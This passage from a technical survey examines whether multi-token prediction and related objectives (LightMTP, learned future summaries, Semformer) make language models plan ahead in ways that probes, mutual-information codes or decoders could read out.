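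The theorems don't cover this case. If the arms are 3-7-2-9-4 and 3-6-0-8-1 and the goal is 1, a two-token model starting at 3 has to predict 6 and 0, so the goal isn't one of its targets. Finding 6 takes three steps back from the goal, but finding 0 takes only two. The extra head may therefore help by giving the model an easier version of the same search, which Frydenlund thinks the standard task lacks.

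Results on larger graphs conflict. Huang and colleagues report 100% accuracy with three-token prediction on graphs with five arms of five nodes each. Ahn and colleagues found that separate heads failed on graphs of that size, and *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that both separate heads and DeepSeek's design failed on them, even with four heads. Huang's model had 25 million parameters, about twice as many as Ahn's. Ahn's team also gave each head its own transformer block, which may have handled computation that the trunk would otherwise have had to learn. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

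Experiments on binary trees test whether multi-token prediction helps only by making the teacher-forcing shortcut less harmful. A tree branches at every intermediate node, so the previous node only narrows the next one to two candidates. Multi-token prediction still outperformed next-token prediction in most settings, especially with little data or a small model. Next-token models improved as data and model size grew, so the advantage on trees is mostly one of efficiency. Huang and colleagues warn that large next-token models with enough data might memorise every possible tree, and they consider the comparison more meaningful when data or capacity is limited.

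### Countdown and 3-SAT

The theory applies less directly to the other two puzzles. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 11, 14, 40 and 97 and the target 19, one answer is (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must be true. The formulas had 7 variables and 45 clauses. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

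| Tokens predicted | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The gain on Countdown is small, and two-token prediction produced almost no gain. These models had 85 million parameters and were trained on a million examples. Each figure is a model's best accuracy at any point in training.

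The 3-SAT models were much smaller, with 5.3 million parameters, and were trained on 50,000 examples, but the gain was very large. A random assignment satisfies 45 random clauses only about 0.25% of the time, so the first value has to fit with all the others. If each variable takes one token, seven heads can predict the whole assignment from the prompt alone, which is close to teacherless training.

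Huang and colleagues report only accuracy for both puzzles. A 3-SAT formula has no goal node from which a model could follow a single path back, so the accuracy gain on 3-SAT needs a different or at least broader explanation.

### Attention in an eight-layer model

Huang and colleagues examined the eight-layer models they had trained on graphs with five arms of five nodes each, to see whether the mechanism also appears in an ordinary transformer. The next-token model solved 97% of its training examples but only 20% of new ones. When it chose the first node of an arm, it attended mainly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8. The three-token model solved all the training and new examples, and it attended mainly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4.

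The attention maps don't confirm backward search, although the researchers say they do. Any model that reliably picks the right arm has to use the goal, so it's unsurprising that this one attends to it. If the path is 49-63-31-73-18, backward search should go from 18 to 73, then to 31 and 63. The maps average over eight attention heads and 544 examples, and they don't establish that sequence. The researchers also report no experiment that replaces hidden states to see whether the answer changes.

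### The same search under next-token training

An ordinary next-token model provides much better evidence of backward search. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in 16-node binary trees. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

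The first layer links the two ends of each edge, much as in the two-layer circuit, and copies the goal to the position where the model will write the next node. The second layer then adds the node just above the goal, the third adds the node above that, and so on up the tree.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, replacing an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head contributes only that node, the replacement should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. Someone who knew the algorithm could therefore read part of the route from the hidden states, one node per layer, and have good reason to think that the model uses it.

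On longer paths, the model also works backward from other nodes in parallel and stores the resulting pieces of path at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. A linear probe could recover these pieces with an F1 score of about 93%, where F1 penalises both missed edges and false ones. Replacing the states at those positions had at most a minimal effect on paths of up to five edges but a large effect on longer ones. When the search still fell short, the model favoured child nodes that were not dead ends. Someone who inspected only the final position would miss some of the search and could mistake this preference for a plan.

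A model can therefore learn backward search without multi-token training. The trees that Brinkmann and colleagues used contain both short and long searches, which fits Frydenlund's explanation of when next-token training succeeds. On path-star graphs, where next-token training struggles to begin learning the search, extra prediction heads can help.

A model can also do the same search in its output. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that first writes the path from the goal back to the root, then writes it in the required order. As with reversed path-star targets, a person can read the intermediate steps in the text.

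### Reading a graph from the weights

*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) looks for readable structure in the weights instead of the hidden states. The models learned one fixed graph from example paths and received only a start and a target at test time. Some test pairs required combining separate examples. For instance, the training data might include a path from A to B and another from B to C, but none from A to C.

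They simplified the model until it scored each candidate $k$ for the next node as

$$\text{score}(k) = W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{j,k}$$

where $i$ is the current node and $j$ the target. $W^M$ records which nodes are neighbours, and $W^V$ records from which nodes the model can reach each target. To predict one node further, a transfer layer multiplies these scores by another matrix, and the same output head then reads the result. Since the second node must be a neighbour of the first, this matrix should turn into a table of the graph's edges.

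The transfer layer largely learned the graph's edges. In a 100-node graph, its entries for real edges averaged 0.82 and the rest averaged −0.01. When Zhong and colleagues also gave the layer the correct next node during training, the averages were 4.01 and −0.05.

The second prediction also improved $W^V$. In the simplified model, true connections that never appeared in the training paths had an average weight of 0.31, compared with −1.21 where no route existed. But the second prediction also added some noise to $W^M$, with small positive weights on certain edges that don't exist.

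The table is a readable map of the graph but not a plan, because it lists the allowed moves without showing which route the model will take. The model also doesn't use the transfer layer when it generates a path. In the simplified version, it picks a neighbour that seems to lead to the target, then does the same at the next node. It can reach the target without ever storing a route, so even a perfect readout of its weights wouldn't reveal one.

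Whether multi-token prediction improved accuracy depended on its design. Separate heads did better than next-token training on the test pairs that required the most combining, but worse overall: two-token prediction scored 88.7% and next-token training 89.3%. Separate heads also did worse at every training size on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks. With the largest training set, next-token training solved 77.9%, separate two-token heads solved 76.3%, and a version with the correct next node and a six-layer transfer module solved 85.7%.

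### What would have to hold in ordinary text

Huang and colleagues' proof covers a two-layer model and a three-node path. To make the analysis tractable, they chose an architecture that keeps each layer's output in a separate part of the vector. They also fixed the extra head to read only the first layer's part, based on patterns they saw in trained two-layer models. In a standard language model, however, every output head sits on top of the whole trunk, so an extra head's gradient passes through all the layers. Some of that gradient can still reach the early layers fairly directly, because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Whether this is enough for a deep model to learn its layers in the same order remains an open question.

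The model would also need to know the goal before it could search backward. If asked to prove a given statement, it could start from that statement, but if asked for a story, it would usually have to choose an ending first. The path-star circuit doesn't show how a model would make that choice, which may be what an overseer most wants to see.

For backward search to help on other tasks, working back from the goal would have to be easier than working forward from the start. This is true on a path-star graph, but many different middles can lead to the same ending in a story, and a mathematical statement can have many proofs.

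The extra heads would also need to predict far enough ahead. In the three-node puzzle, the goal is only two tokens ahead, so the extra head predicts it directly. The heads in current large models predict only a few tokens ahead, while the end of a proof may be hundreds of tokens away. Training could still build up a long search from short ones, but the small-graph results don't show that it would.

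Finally, someone would have to find where the search takes place. The goal appears in the first layer of the two-layer model and in layers 3 and 4 of the eight-layer model. Brinkmann's model keeps parts of its search at commas. A good next test would replace the goal information in the eight-layer model with goal information from another arm. If the model searches backward as claimed, the nodes in between should change along with the first node it writes.

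## Whether hidden states carry more of the future after multi-token training

In Huang and colleagues' two-layer circuit, training on a second prediction target puts the goal into a hidden state that then helps choose the next token. Researchers have looked for similar effects in larger models by training pairs of models that differ mainly in their objective and comparing their hidden states. Multi-token training seems to make the next few tokens easier to read from a model's last layer. There is much less evidence that it makes a model look further ahead, and the model may not use the extra information even when it is easier to read.

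### Compressing hidden states into codes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues estimated mutual information rather than using probes, partly because a probe's score depends on how predictable its target is. A probe scores perfectly on a token that never changes, even though the hidden state contributes nothing. Mutual information is zero for such a token because there is no uncertainty for the hidden state to reduce.

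Raw hidden states contain too many numbers for a reliable estimate, so the team compressed them first:

1. They collected the hidden states from every position in the prompt and every layer except the last. In one path-finding task, this came to about 591,000 numbers per prompt.
2. A small network compressed these numbers into one vector and replaced it with the nearest of 256 learned vectors. The index of that learned vector is the prompt's code. The network learned by trying to reconstruct the original hidden states from it.
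3. A second network did the same for the last-layer hidden state behind each token the model wrote, using 64 codes. That state determines the model's next-token probabilities, so its code roughly summarises a decision.
4. They counted how often each prompt code occurred together with each decision code.

If $p(a,b)$ is the frequency of prompt code $a$ with decision code $b$, the mutual information is

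$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose there were only two prompt codes and two decision codes, all equally common. The mutual information would be one bit if prompt code 1 always came with decision code 1 and prompt code 2 with decision code 2, and zero if all four combinations were equally common.

A code with 256 options carries at most eight bits. In the task with 591,000 numbers per prompt, the reconstruction error averaged 75% of the size of the hidden states, so the codes left out much of the information in those states, possibly including parts of a plan. But on artificial data with a known answer, the method correctly ranked relationships by strength.

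Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also divided each value by the largest one across the later positions when they measured how far ahead a model's hidden states carry information. The resulting curve shows how quickly information falls off with distance, but not how much information there is. If multi-token training doubled the information about every later decision, the curve would look the same. The researchers use the values only to study trends within one setting.

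### Grammar and path-finding

The study compared 12-layer models, some trained with next-token prediction and others with Gloeckle and colleagues' separate heads. The first task was an artificial language whose grammar mostly restricts which tokens can appear near each other. In the next-token model, the prompt shared about a fifth as much information with the decision ten tokens later as with the first decision. In the multi-token model, trained to predict four tokens at a time, the shared information followed a similar curve but fell slightly more slowly over those ten tokens.

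In the path-finding tasks, each graph had two correct paths from the start to the goal and one or two decoys that led elsewhere. Short paths had two intermediate nodes, and long paths had four. On short paths, the prompt codes of both models shared more information with the decision about the second intermediate node than with the decision about the first, which resembles working backward from the goal. On long paths, the shared information stayed high for all four intermediate nodes, and multi-token training spread it slightly more evenly.

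Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also asked whether the hidden states contained the correct path the model didn't take. For problems the model solved, they divided the prompt's information about that path by its information about a decoy. A ratio above 1 suggests the model had distinguished the two before it wrote anything. The table gives the means and standard deviations of this ratio.

| Objective | Short paths: accuracy | Short paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio |
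|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 7.60 ± 0.78 | 0.60 ± 0.01 | 1.45 ± 0.01 |
| Multi-token | 0.88 ± 0.05 | 6.29 ± 0.17 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 1.82 ± 0.27 |

The long paths favour multi-token training and the short ones favour next-token training, though the standard deviations are large enough that neither difference in the ratio is secure. (The ratios for short and long paths come from different calculations, so path length may not explain the drop between them.)

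The accuracy gap on long paths is much clearer, but it makes the ratios harder to interpret. Those graphs had two correct arms and one decoy, so a model that picked an arm at random and followed it would succeed about two-thirds of the time. The next-token model solved 60% and could have done so largely by guessing. The multi-token model must have used the goal at least some of the time, so its higher ratio may just reflect that it had learned the task.

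The paper's introduction says that multi-token training modestly reduces myopic behaviour, but its conclusion reports "no consistent differences" between the objectives. The data support the statement in the conclusion. The comparison doesn't cover natural language, because the experiment on web text used only a next-token model.

### LightMTP and its targets

Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, found a clearer difference in models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters trained on educational web text. Their own objective trains the model to predict its later hidden states. In "She flew to New York on Monday", the model at "to" has to predict the hidden state it will compute at "Monday", four tokens later. The model computes this target at layer 16 of 24, after reading the correct words in between.

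A small two-layer network makes the prediction from the last hidden state at "to". If $\hat v$ is the predicted vector and $v$ the actual one, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{\hat v \cdot v}{\lVert \hat v\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

The term in brackets is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. Training adjusts the trunk through $\hat v$ but not through $v$, so the model can't lower the loss directly by moving the target toward the prediction. This version is called LightMTP-S. A second version, LightMTP-C, predicts the hidden states at all four upcoming positions. Some runs also included a penalty that keeps hidden states at different positions from becoming too similar.

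The added network accounts for at most 1% of the parameters, and developers discard it after training. Keeping it wouldn't help an overseer much, since its output is another vector that someone would have to decode.

Czinczoll and colleagues compared LightMTP with next-token training and four other methods. Two used separate heads, one with a transformer layer in each and the other with only a linear layer. The third used DeepSeek's sequential modules. The fourth, Future Summaries, trained the model to predict the hidden state of another model that reads the text backward. Their version of DeepSeek's method used three modules and a loss weight of 1, while DeepSeek-V3 used one module and a weight of 0.3 or less, so its poor results may not apply to DeepSeek's own models.

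### What the probes found and what it cost

After training, the researchers froze each model and trained linear probes on its last hidden state to predict the token at each distance from 1 to 20. They used the same positions in held-out text for every model, which removes much of the problem with predictable targets. All the multi-token methods made later tokens easier to predict than next-token training did, at least at short distances. Linear heads gave the largest gains from two to five tokens ahead, but their advantage then shrank, and from twelve tokens on they did worse than next-token training. LightMTP's gains at short distances were moderate, but it lost less accuracy on the next token.

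The gains from linear heads thus appeared mostly at the distances those heads had learned to predict. The reversal at twelve tokens may not matter much, because the probes Ma and Rui trained on ordinary prose predicted no better than word frequencies even at eight tokens. Czinczoll and colleagues had far more probe data, so their probes may have detected weaker information, but probes predicting that far ahead probably still rely heavily on common words.

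To compare the methods, Czinczoll and colleagues define an anticipation cost:

$$\text{anticipation cost} = \frac{\text{increase in next-token loss}}{\text{gain in probe accuracy on later tokens}}$$

Methods can be compared by how much loss they add for each percentage point they gain on later tokens, with both measured relative to next-token training. A method that added 0.01 bits per byte to the loss and gained 5 percentage points would add 0.002 bits per byte per point. The four methods that added the least loss per point were all versions of LightMTP, and linear heads came fifth. DeepSeek's design and Future Summaries added about a hundred times as much loss per point as the best version of LightMTP.

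That factor of a hundred is less dramatic than it looks, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The basic LightMTP-C had the same byte-level perplexity as next-token training to three decimal places, 1.683. The ratio of added perplexity to added information can also be high either because perplexity rose a lot or because the probes found little. DeepSeek's design raised perplexity to 1.762, so it clearly harmed next-token prediction. Future Summaries raised it only to 1.685, so its high ratio probably means that the probes found little extra information about nearby tokens, perhaps because a summary of a long continuation doesn't contain much of it.

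Later tokens can become easier to decode from a model's hidden states even as the model's performance gets worse. Adding the penalty on similar hidden states to LightMTP made later tokens easier to decode, but worsened perplexity and accuracy on LAMBADA, where a model must guess the last word of a passage using context from well before the final sentence. For LightMTP-S, LAMBADA accuracy fell from 43.3% to 42.3%.

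Models trained with linear heads show the same thing on a larger scale. They had the best probe scores for tokens two to five positions ahead, but did worse than next-token models on perplexity, LAMBADA and the average of 22 benchmarks, despite training on about 21% more text.

### Countdown and dead ends

Multi-token training helped on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. Czinczoll and colleagues trained on 500,000 problems and tested on targets that did not appear in training. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over three runs.

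| Method | Looking 4 tokens ahead | Looking 8 tokens ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads with a transformer layer | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| Separate linear heads | 55.8 | 58.9 |
| Sequential modules | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| LightMTP-C | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| LightMTP-S | 55.5 | 56.7 |

Next-token training solved 46.4%. Future Summaries averaged only 34.9%, mainly because two of its three runs became unstable late in training.

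The team did not probe the models it tested on Countdown. That task had its own tokenizer, so it needed separately trained models, and the head sizes the team reports for it match its 12-layer models of about 0.3 billion parameters. The experiments therefore don't establish that models plan better when more information about the future can be decoded from their hidden states.

The Countdown results do give some evidence about how the models choose. An answer consists of three equations, and after each one we can check whether the target is still reachable. Take the numbers 11, 14, 40 and 97 and the target 19. If a model starts with 97 − 40 = 57, it can continue with 14 − 11 = 3 and 57 / 3 = 19. If it starts with 11 + 14 = 25, its arithmetic is correct, but 25, 40 and 97 can't make 19.

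At their best settings, LightMTP, separate heads and sequential modules all kept the target reachable more often than next-token training did, throughout the answer. Czinczoll and colleagues conclude that these models plan ahead. The models do take the target into account better when they write the first equation, which is more informative than final accuracy alone. But they might have learned which first equations tend to work for a given target without working out the remaining ones. If so, a readout taken before the first equation would not recover the full solution, even in a model that usually chose that equation well.

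The researchers also expected better lookahead in code, where a program must import a library before using it. One next-token model wrote a function that called `math.sqrt` without ever importing `math`. Naming and syntax errors like this made up 13.8% of failed programs after next-token training and about 10.9% after either version of LightMTP. But the next-token figure had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across runs, so the improvement could be due to chance.

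### Merged histories and illegal shortcuts

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that multi-token training can improve how a model represents the future while damaging how it represents the path there. They start from the belief state, a compact internal state that keeps the information from the history that matters for predicting what comes next. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, a model with good belief states should represent their situations the same way.

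They argue that a multi-token loss makes hidden states more similar when they lead to the same later token, even if their next tokens differ. The proof treats training as approximately linear, which real transformers eventually depart from. They also measured the effect in six-layer models trained to find paths in 100-node graphs, where each token was a step from one node number to another. They compared last-layer hidden states that shared the token two steps ahead but not the next one. On a random graph, these pairs were more similar than random pairs by 0.027 after next-token training and by 0.210 after two-token training, on a scale where identical directions score 1. The effect was generally strongest at the distance that a model had learned to predict.

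They also report that hidden states reached by different routes to the same position, with the same goal, became more alike. On the random graph, their similarity rose from 0.29 under next-token training to 0.44 with four-token prediction. They describe the increases in their control groups as minor, but similarity between states with the same goal and different positions rose more, from 0.11 to 0.30. On that graph, the model may mostly have been representing the goal more strongly. The street-like graph fits their account better, because similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.32 for matching positions and only from 0.09 to 0.12 for different ones.

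A tiny linear model shows how this merging can go wrong. The training data contain two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. To predict two steps ahead from A, the model predicts the next node and then applies a second matrix to the result. Training makes that matrix map both C and D to E. Predicting D after A would therefore also help the model predict E, so training strengthens A→D, although no such edge appears in the data.

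Zhong and colleagues call the resulting errors structural hallucinations. On the random graph, the total probability their models assigned to legal next steps fell from 99.5% with next-token training to 98.5% with four-token prediction. On the street-like graph, it fell from 99.8% to 98.9%. If the random graph's probabilities held at every step of a ten-step path, the chance of sampling at least one illegal step would rise from about 5% to 14%.

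The researchers then trained 12-layer models on taxi routes in Manhattan. Eight-token prediction raised the accuracy of a probe for the current intersection from 92.6% to 96.4%, but it made the model worse at telling different situations apart. The researchers compared pairs of situations that differed in location or destination, and collected the continuations that the model accepted in only one of the two. The share of these that correctly reflected the map fell from 0.357 to 0.293. The models still produced valid routes about as often as before. An overseer who relied only on the probe would have missed the decline in the model's ability to distinguish which moves were possible where.

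The proposed remedy trains each forecast to be closer to both the hidden state the model computes after reading the correct intermediate tokens and the embedding of the token it is predicting. With four-token prediction on the random graph, this raised the probability of legal steps from 98.5% to 99.0%, still below the next-token model's 99.5%.

### Easier to decode or more heavily used

Czinczoll and colleagues expected their probe scores to rise because they probed the last layer, where the extra prediction heads attach. Zhong and colleagues also measured hidden states at the last layer. In a transformer, each layer's attention heads take their input from the layer below, so later positions have no access to the last layer's output. Any information about "Monday" in the last-layer hidden state at "to" can therefore affect the text only by changing the next token. The same information may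 also be present in lower layers, where later positions can use it, but a last-layer probe can't show whether it is.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the layers that later positions can read and found no consistent difference. Their codes may have been too coarse to detect one, and their models were much smaller than Czinczoll's. Still, the clearest increases are in the part of the model where extra information is least able to act as a plan.

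A training loss can make later tokens easier to decode from a layer even when those tokens aren't training targets. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B, an open model from Meta, with a version trained further to predict the next token from earlier layers. At every intermediate layer, linear readouts of this version predicted the next token more accurately, by up to 22 percentage points, and the tokens two and three places ahead by smaller margins. At the last layer, the original model predicted the next token as well or better. Probe scores therefore depend heavily on where in the model the training loss applies, so comparing two objectives at a single layer can be misleading.

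*SEED* (2026) uses similar probes to explain why multi-token training helps on benchmarks. It compares versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on tokens one to five places ahead. The paper argues that predicting several tokens from one hidden state encourages the model to plan implicitly, but probes alone can't establish this.

Activation patching would test this, but the teams led by Ustaomeroglu, Czinczoll and Zhong based their conclusions on codes, probes, similarities and the models' output. Countdown would suit such a test because Czinczoll and colleagues put eight empty pause tokens between each problem and its solution, giving their models room to compute before writing the first equation. A researcher could take two problems with the same numbers but different targets, swap the hidden states at the pause tokens, and check whether the first equation now suits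 the other target. If the swap changed the output more often in a multi-token model than in its next-token counterpart, that would be evidence that multi-token training made the model rely more on information it computed in advance.

All the models in these comparisons have fewer than 2 billion parameters. Anyone can probe a large open model such as DeepSeek-V3, but to find out what its objective changed, they would need a matching model trained without the multi-token module. DeepSeek compared smaller models with and without the module, but the benchmark scores don't show whether the models' hidden states differed.

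## Predicting a summary or a hidden state of the future

Multi-token prediction mostly trains a model on the next few tokens, but an overseer may want to read plans that extend over a page. Researchers have therefore tried training models to predict other targets, such as which words will appear later, a compressed version of the answer, or the model's own next hidden state. An overseer can read some of these targets directly but needs a decoder for others.

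### Why adding heads does not reach far enough

Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, tested models with extra heads on path-star graphs with two arms, where guessing succeeds half the time. With arms of six nodes, one extra head raised accuracy from 45% to 66%, and three raised it to 98%. With arms of eight nodes, models with one to four extra heads all scored 48% or lower. Four extra heads reach five tokens ahead, which is short of the goal node.

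Predicting exact tokens also gets harder with distance. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji trained a small model with sixteen heads, in a design where each extra head adds a transformer layer. Heads that predicted further ahead had higher losses, and those losses fell more slowly. After "She flew to", a model may be able to predict that a hotel will come up soon, but not which word will come exactly sixteen places later.

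Training a single extra head to predict a token further ahead takes less compute but works badly. Mahajan and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with one extra head that predicted a token drawn at random from a window of later tokens. Widening the window from 4 to 32 tokens lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 63.9% to 59.8%. A model whose extra head always predicted the token after next scored 67.8%. A random later token is often unpredictable or unimportant, so a better target has to combine many tokens or filter them.

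### Sets and rankings of upcoming words

The simplest target that Mahajan and colleagues propose is the set of words that occur in a window, in any order. In "She flew to New York on Monday", with a window of four tokens, the target at "to" is "York", "on" and "Monday". It leaves out "New" because the next-token head already predicts that. Let $a_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is in the set and 0 otherwise, and let $\sigma(z_i)$ be the head's output for that token, a number between 0 and 1. The loss added to the next-token loss is

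$$L_{\text{set}} = -\sum_i w_i\,\big[a_i \log \sigma(z_i) + (1-a_i)\log(1-\sigma(z_i))\big]$$

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The weights $w_i$ make distinctive words such as "Monday" count for more than common ones such as "on". Suppose the weights are equal and the head gives "York" 0.8, "on" 0.9 and "Monday" 0.5. These words add 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 1.02 to the loss. If the head also gives 0.5 to "Tuesday", which doesn't appear, that adds another 0.69.

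Models trained with word-set prediction solved the path-star graphs every time, both with six-node arms and with eight-node arms. The set contains all the remaining nodes of the correct arm, some of which are only a step or two from the goal. The model therefore learns from easy searches as well as hard ones, which it needs according to Frydenlund's account.

A person can read the head's output as a list of words with a score for each. Mahajan and colleagues used windows of up to 100 tokens. The scores don't show word order, so an overseer who saw only them couldn't tell "keep the original and delete the copy" from "delete the original and keep the copy", which contain the same words.

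Token order prediction, the method that Zuhri and colleagues propose, keeps some of the order. The head scores every token in the vocabulary, and training pushes it to give higher scores to tokens that appear sooner. If a token first appears $d$ places ahead in a window of $W$ tokens, its target score is $W-d$. Tokens that don't appear get $-\infty$. With target scores $y_t$ and the head's scores $\hat y_t$, the loss is

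$$L_{\text{order}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}(y_t)\cdot \log \mathrm{softmax}(\hat y_t)$$

where softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. In the travel example, with $W=4$, the target scores at "to" are 3 for "New", 2 for "York", 1 for "on" and 0 for "Monday". The corresponding weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

These weights shrink by a factor of about 2.7 with each place, however wide the window is. If the next four tokens are all different, they get about 98% of the weight, even in a window of thousands of tokens. So the head learns mostly about the near future, which may be why Zuhri and colleagues found no consistent benefit from widening the window from 4 tokens to 4,096.

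The loss also combines how soon a word will appear and how likely it is into a single weight. A word that is certain to come two places ahead gets the same weight as a word with a 37% chance of coming next and no chance of coming later. If "delete" appeared near the top of the ranking, an overseer wouldn't know whether the model was certain to write it soon or might write it next.

Token order prediction needs only one extra output layer. Zuhri and colleagues compared it with next-token training, separate heads and DeepSeek's design, and at 7 billion parameters it did best on seven of nine language benchmarks. After further training on mathematics and code, it scored higher than next-token training on GSM8K (55.6% versus 53.5%) but lower on MATH, a harder set of problems (20.4% versus 21.7%). Unlike the other methods, it solved path-star graphs with five arms of five nodes.

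### Learned summaries and codes

A word set counts every word in the window, including words that have nothing to do with the current sentence. Mahajan and colleagues' main method filters them with a second language model that reads text from right to left. In the travel example, this reverse model reads "Monday", "on" and "York" and has to predict "New". Its hidden state at that point, $r_{t+2}$, becomes the target for the forward model's extra head at "to":

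$$L_{\text{summary}} = \lVert A(x_1,\dots,x_t) - r_{t+2} \rVert^2$$

Here $A$ is the extra head's output. Training pushes the reverse model to keep only the parts of the future that help it predict "New", so its hidden state should leave out much of the rest.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this idea on a version of the family task in which each sequence contains several unrelated families. The model writes three children and their parent before the next family, and knowing the later families doesn't help with the current one. The models eventually learned the task with every method. Learned summaries sped up training for every number of families tested, from two to ten, while word sets helped only up to six.

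They then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens and models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each table cell gives the 3-billion-parameter model's score, then the 8-billion-parameter model's, in percent. For the coding tests (MBPP and HumanEval+) and the mathematics tests, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. ARC is a multiple-choice test with an easy set and a challenge set. The numbers after "Word set" are window lengths.

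| Target | MBPP | HumanEval+ | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 52.1 / 65.7 | 30.1 / 47.8 | 41.0 / 71.6 | 21.3 / 34.2 | 26.3 / 53.1 | 26.3 / 71.8 |
| One separate head | 52.6 / 67.2 | 32.1 / 54.1 | 41.1 / 67.8 | 19.6 / 30.9 | 24.5 / 55.2 | 27.2 / 73.6 |
| DeepSeek's design | 53.7 / 67.8 | 34.8 / 52.6 | 41.7 / 70.4 | 20.1 / 33.5 | 27.4 / 42.6 | 29.3 / 61.7 |
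| Word set, 12 | 52.1 / 66.9 | 30.5 / 50.8 | 41.9 / 69.9 | 20.4 / 33.1 | 25.4 / 56.2 | 26.2 / 73.7 |
| Word set, 100 | 52.4 / 67.1 | 29.3 / 50.0 | 41.7 / 71.4 | 20.9 / 33.1 | 25.4 / 45.9 | 26.2 / 66.2 |
| Learned summary | 52.4 / 68.3 | 30.5 / 54.1 | 43.6 / 70.5 | 21.2 / 35.1 | 25.5 / 55.9 | 27.7 / 76.6 |

At 8 billion parameters, the learned summary had or tied for the best score on four of the six tests. At 3 billion, DeepSeek's design did better on everything except mathematics, although the ARC scores at that size are so close to chance that they are weak evidence.

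The reverse model is as large as the forward one, so the method roughly doubles training compute. Mahajan and colleagues gave every method the same data but not the same compute, arguing that data is now the scarcer resource. When Czinczoll and colleagues tried the method in a smaller model, it had the best accuracy on LAMBADA, 44.4% compared with 43.6% for next-token training, but it barely changed the average over 22 benchmarks.

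The learned summary is hard to read. The reverse model's output head turns hidden states into words, but from this one it would only predict "New", which the forward model already predicts. Extracting "Monday" from the vector would require a probe. Squared error creates another problem when several futures are possible. The head that predicts the summary minimizes the error by outputting the average of their vectors, which may not represent any of those futures.

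Yin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Semformer*, compress the answer itself. They insert a few planning tokens between the prompt and the answer, and train an autoencoder alongside the language model. The autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the answer into short vectors $z_1,\dots,z_k$, and a decoder, which reconstructs the answer from them. The language model has to predict these vectors from its hidden states $h_i$ at the planning tokens, before it has seen the answer:

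$$L = L_{\text{next}} + L_{\text{reconstruct}} + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert z_i - f(h_i)\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is a linear map. After training, the autoencoder is no longer needed, but the planning tokens stay in the input and the answer can attend to them. Unlike the output of a discarded head, their hidden states can therefore influence the whole answer.

With four planning tokens, GPT-2 large solved at least 99% of path-star problems on all eight graph shapes tested, including one with five arms of thirty nodes. When the planning tokens were trained only with the next-token loss, the model still guessed, so the extra computation alone wasn't enough. The method it learned was fairly specific to the training graphs. A model trained on graphs with 20 arms solved 60.2% of problems with 21 arms and 2.8% with 25. On ordinary text, Yin and colleagues trained only a 125-million-parameter model.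 Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 35.6, compared with 37.5 for next-token training, but planning tokens without the code already reduced it to 35.9.

Semformer's code is a vector too, but a decoder for it already exists. A person could feed the predicted code into the autoencoder's decoder and get a draft of the answer before the model generates any of it. Yin and colleagues don't report trying this. On a path-star graph, a correct draft would be convincing evidence that the code contains the path, since the decoder doesn't receive the graph as input and so can't compute the path. A plausible draft in prose would be weaker evidence, because the decoder could produce fluent, plausible text even from a poor code.

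### Hidden states that contain the whole future

Two other methods train the model to sum up the context in belief states. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, use two encoders. A forward encoder $F$ reads the beginning of a text from left to right, and a backward encoder $B$ reads an ending from right to left. Given "She flew to" and "on Monday", one head has to predict "New", the next token, and another has to predict "York", the token just before the ending:

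$$L = -\log p_{\text{next}}(x_{t+1}\mid F, B) - \log p_{\text{prev}}(x_{t+k-1}\mid F, B)$$

Here the beginning stops at position $t$ and the ending starts at position $t+k$. Training combines many beginnings with many endings of the same text. When the model generates text normally, the ending is empty.

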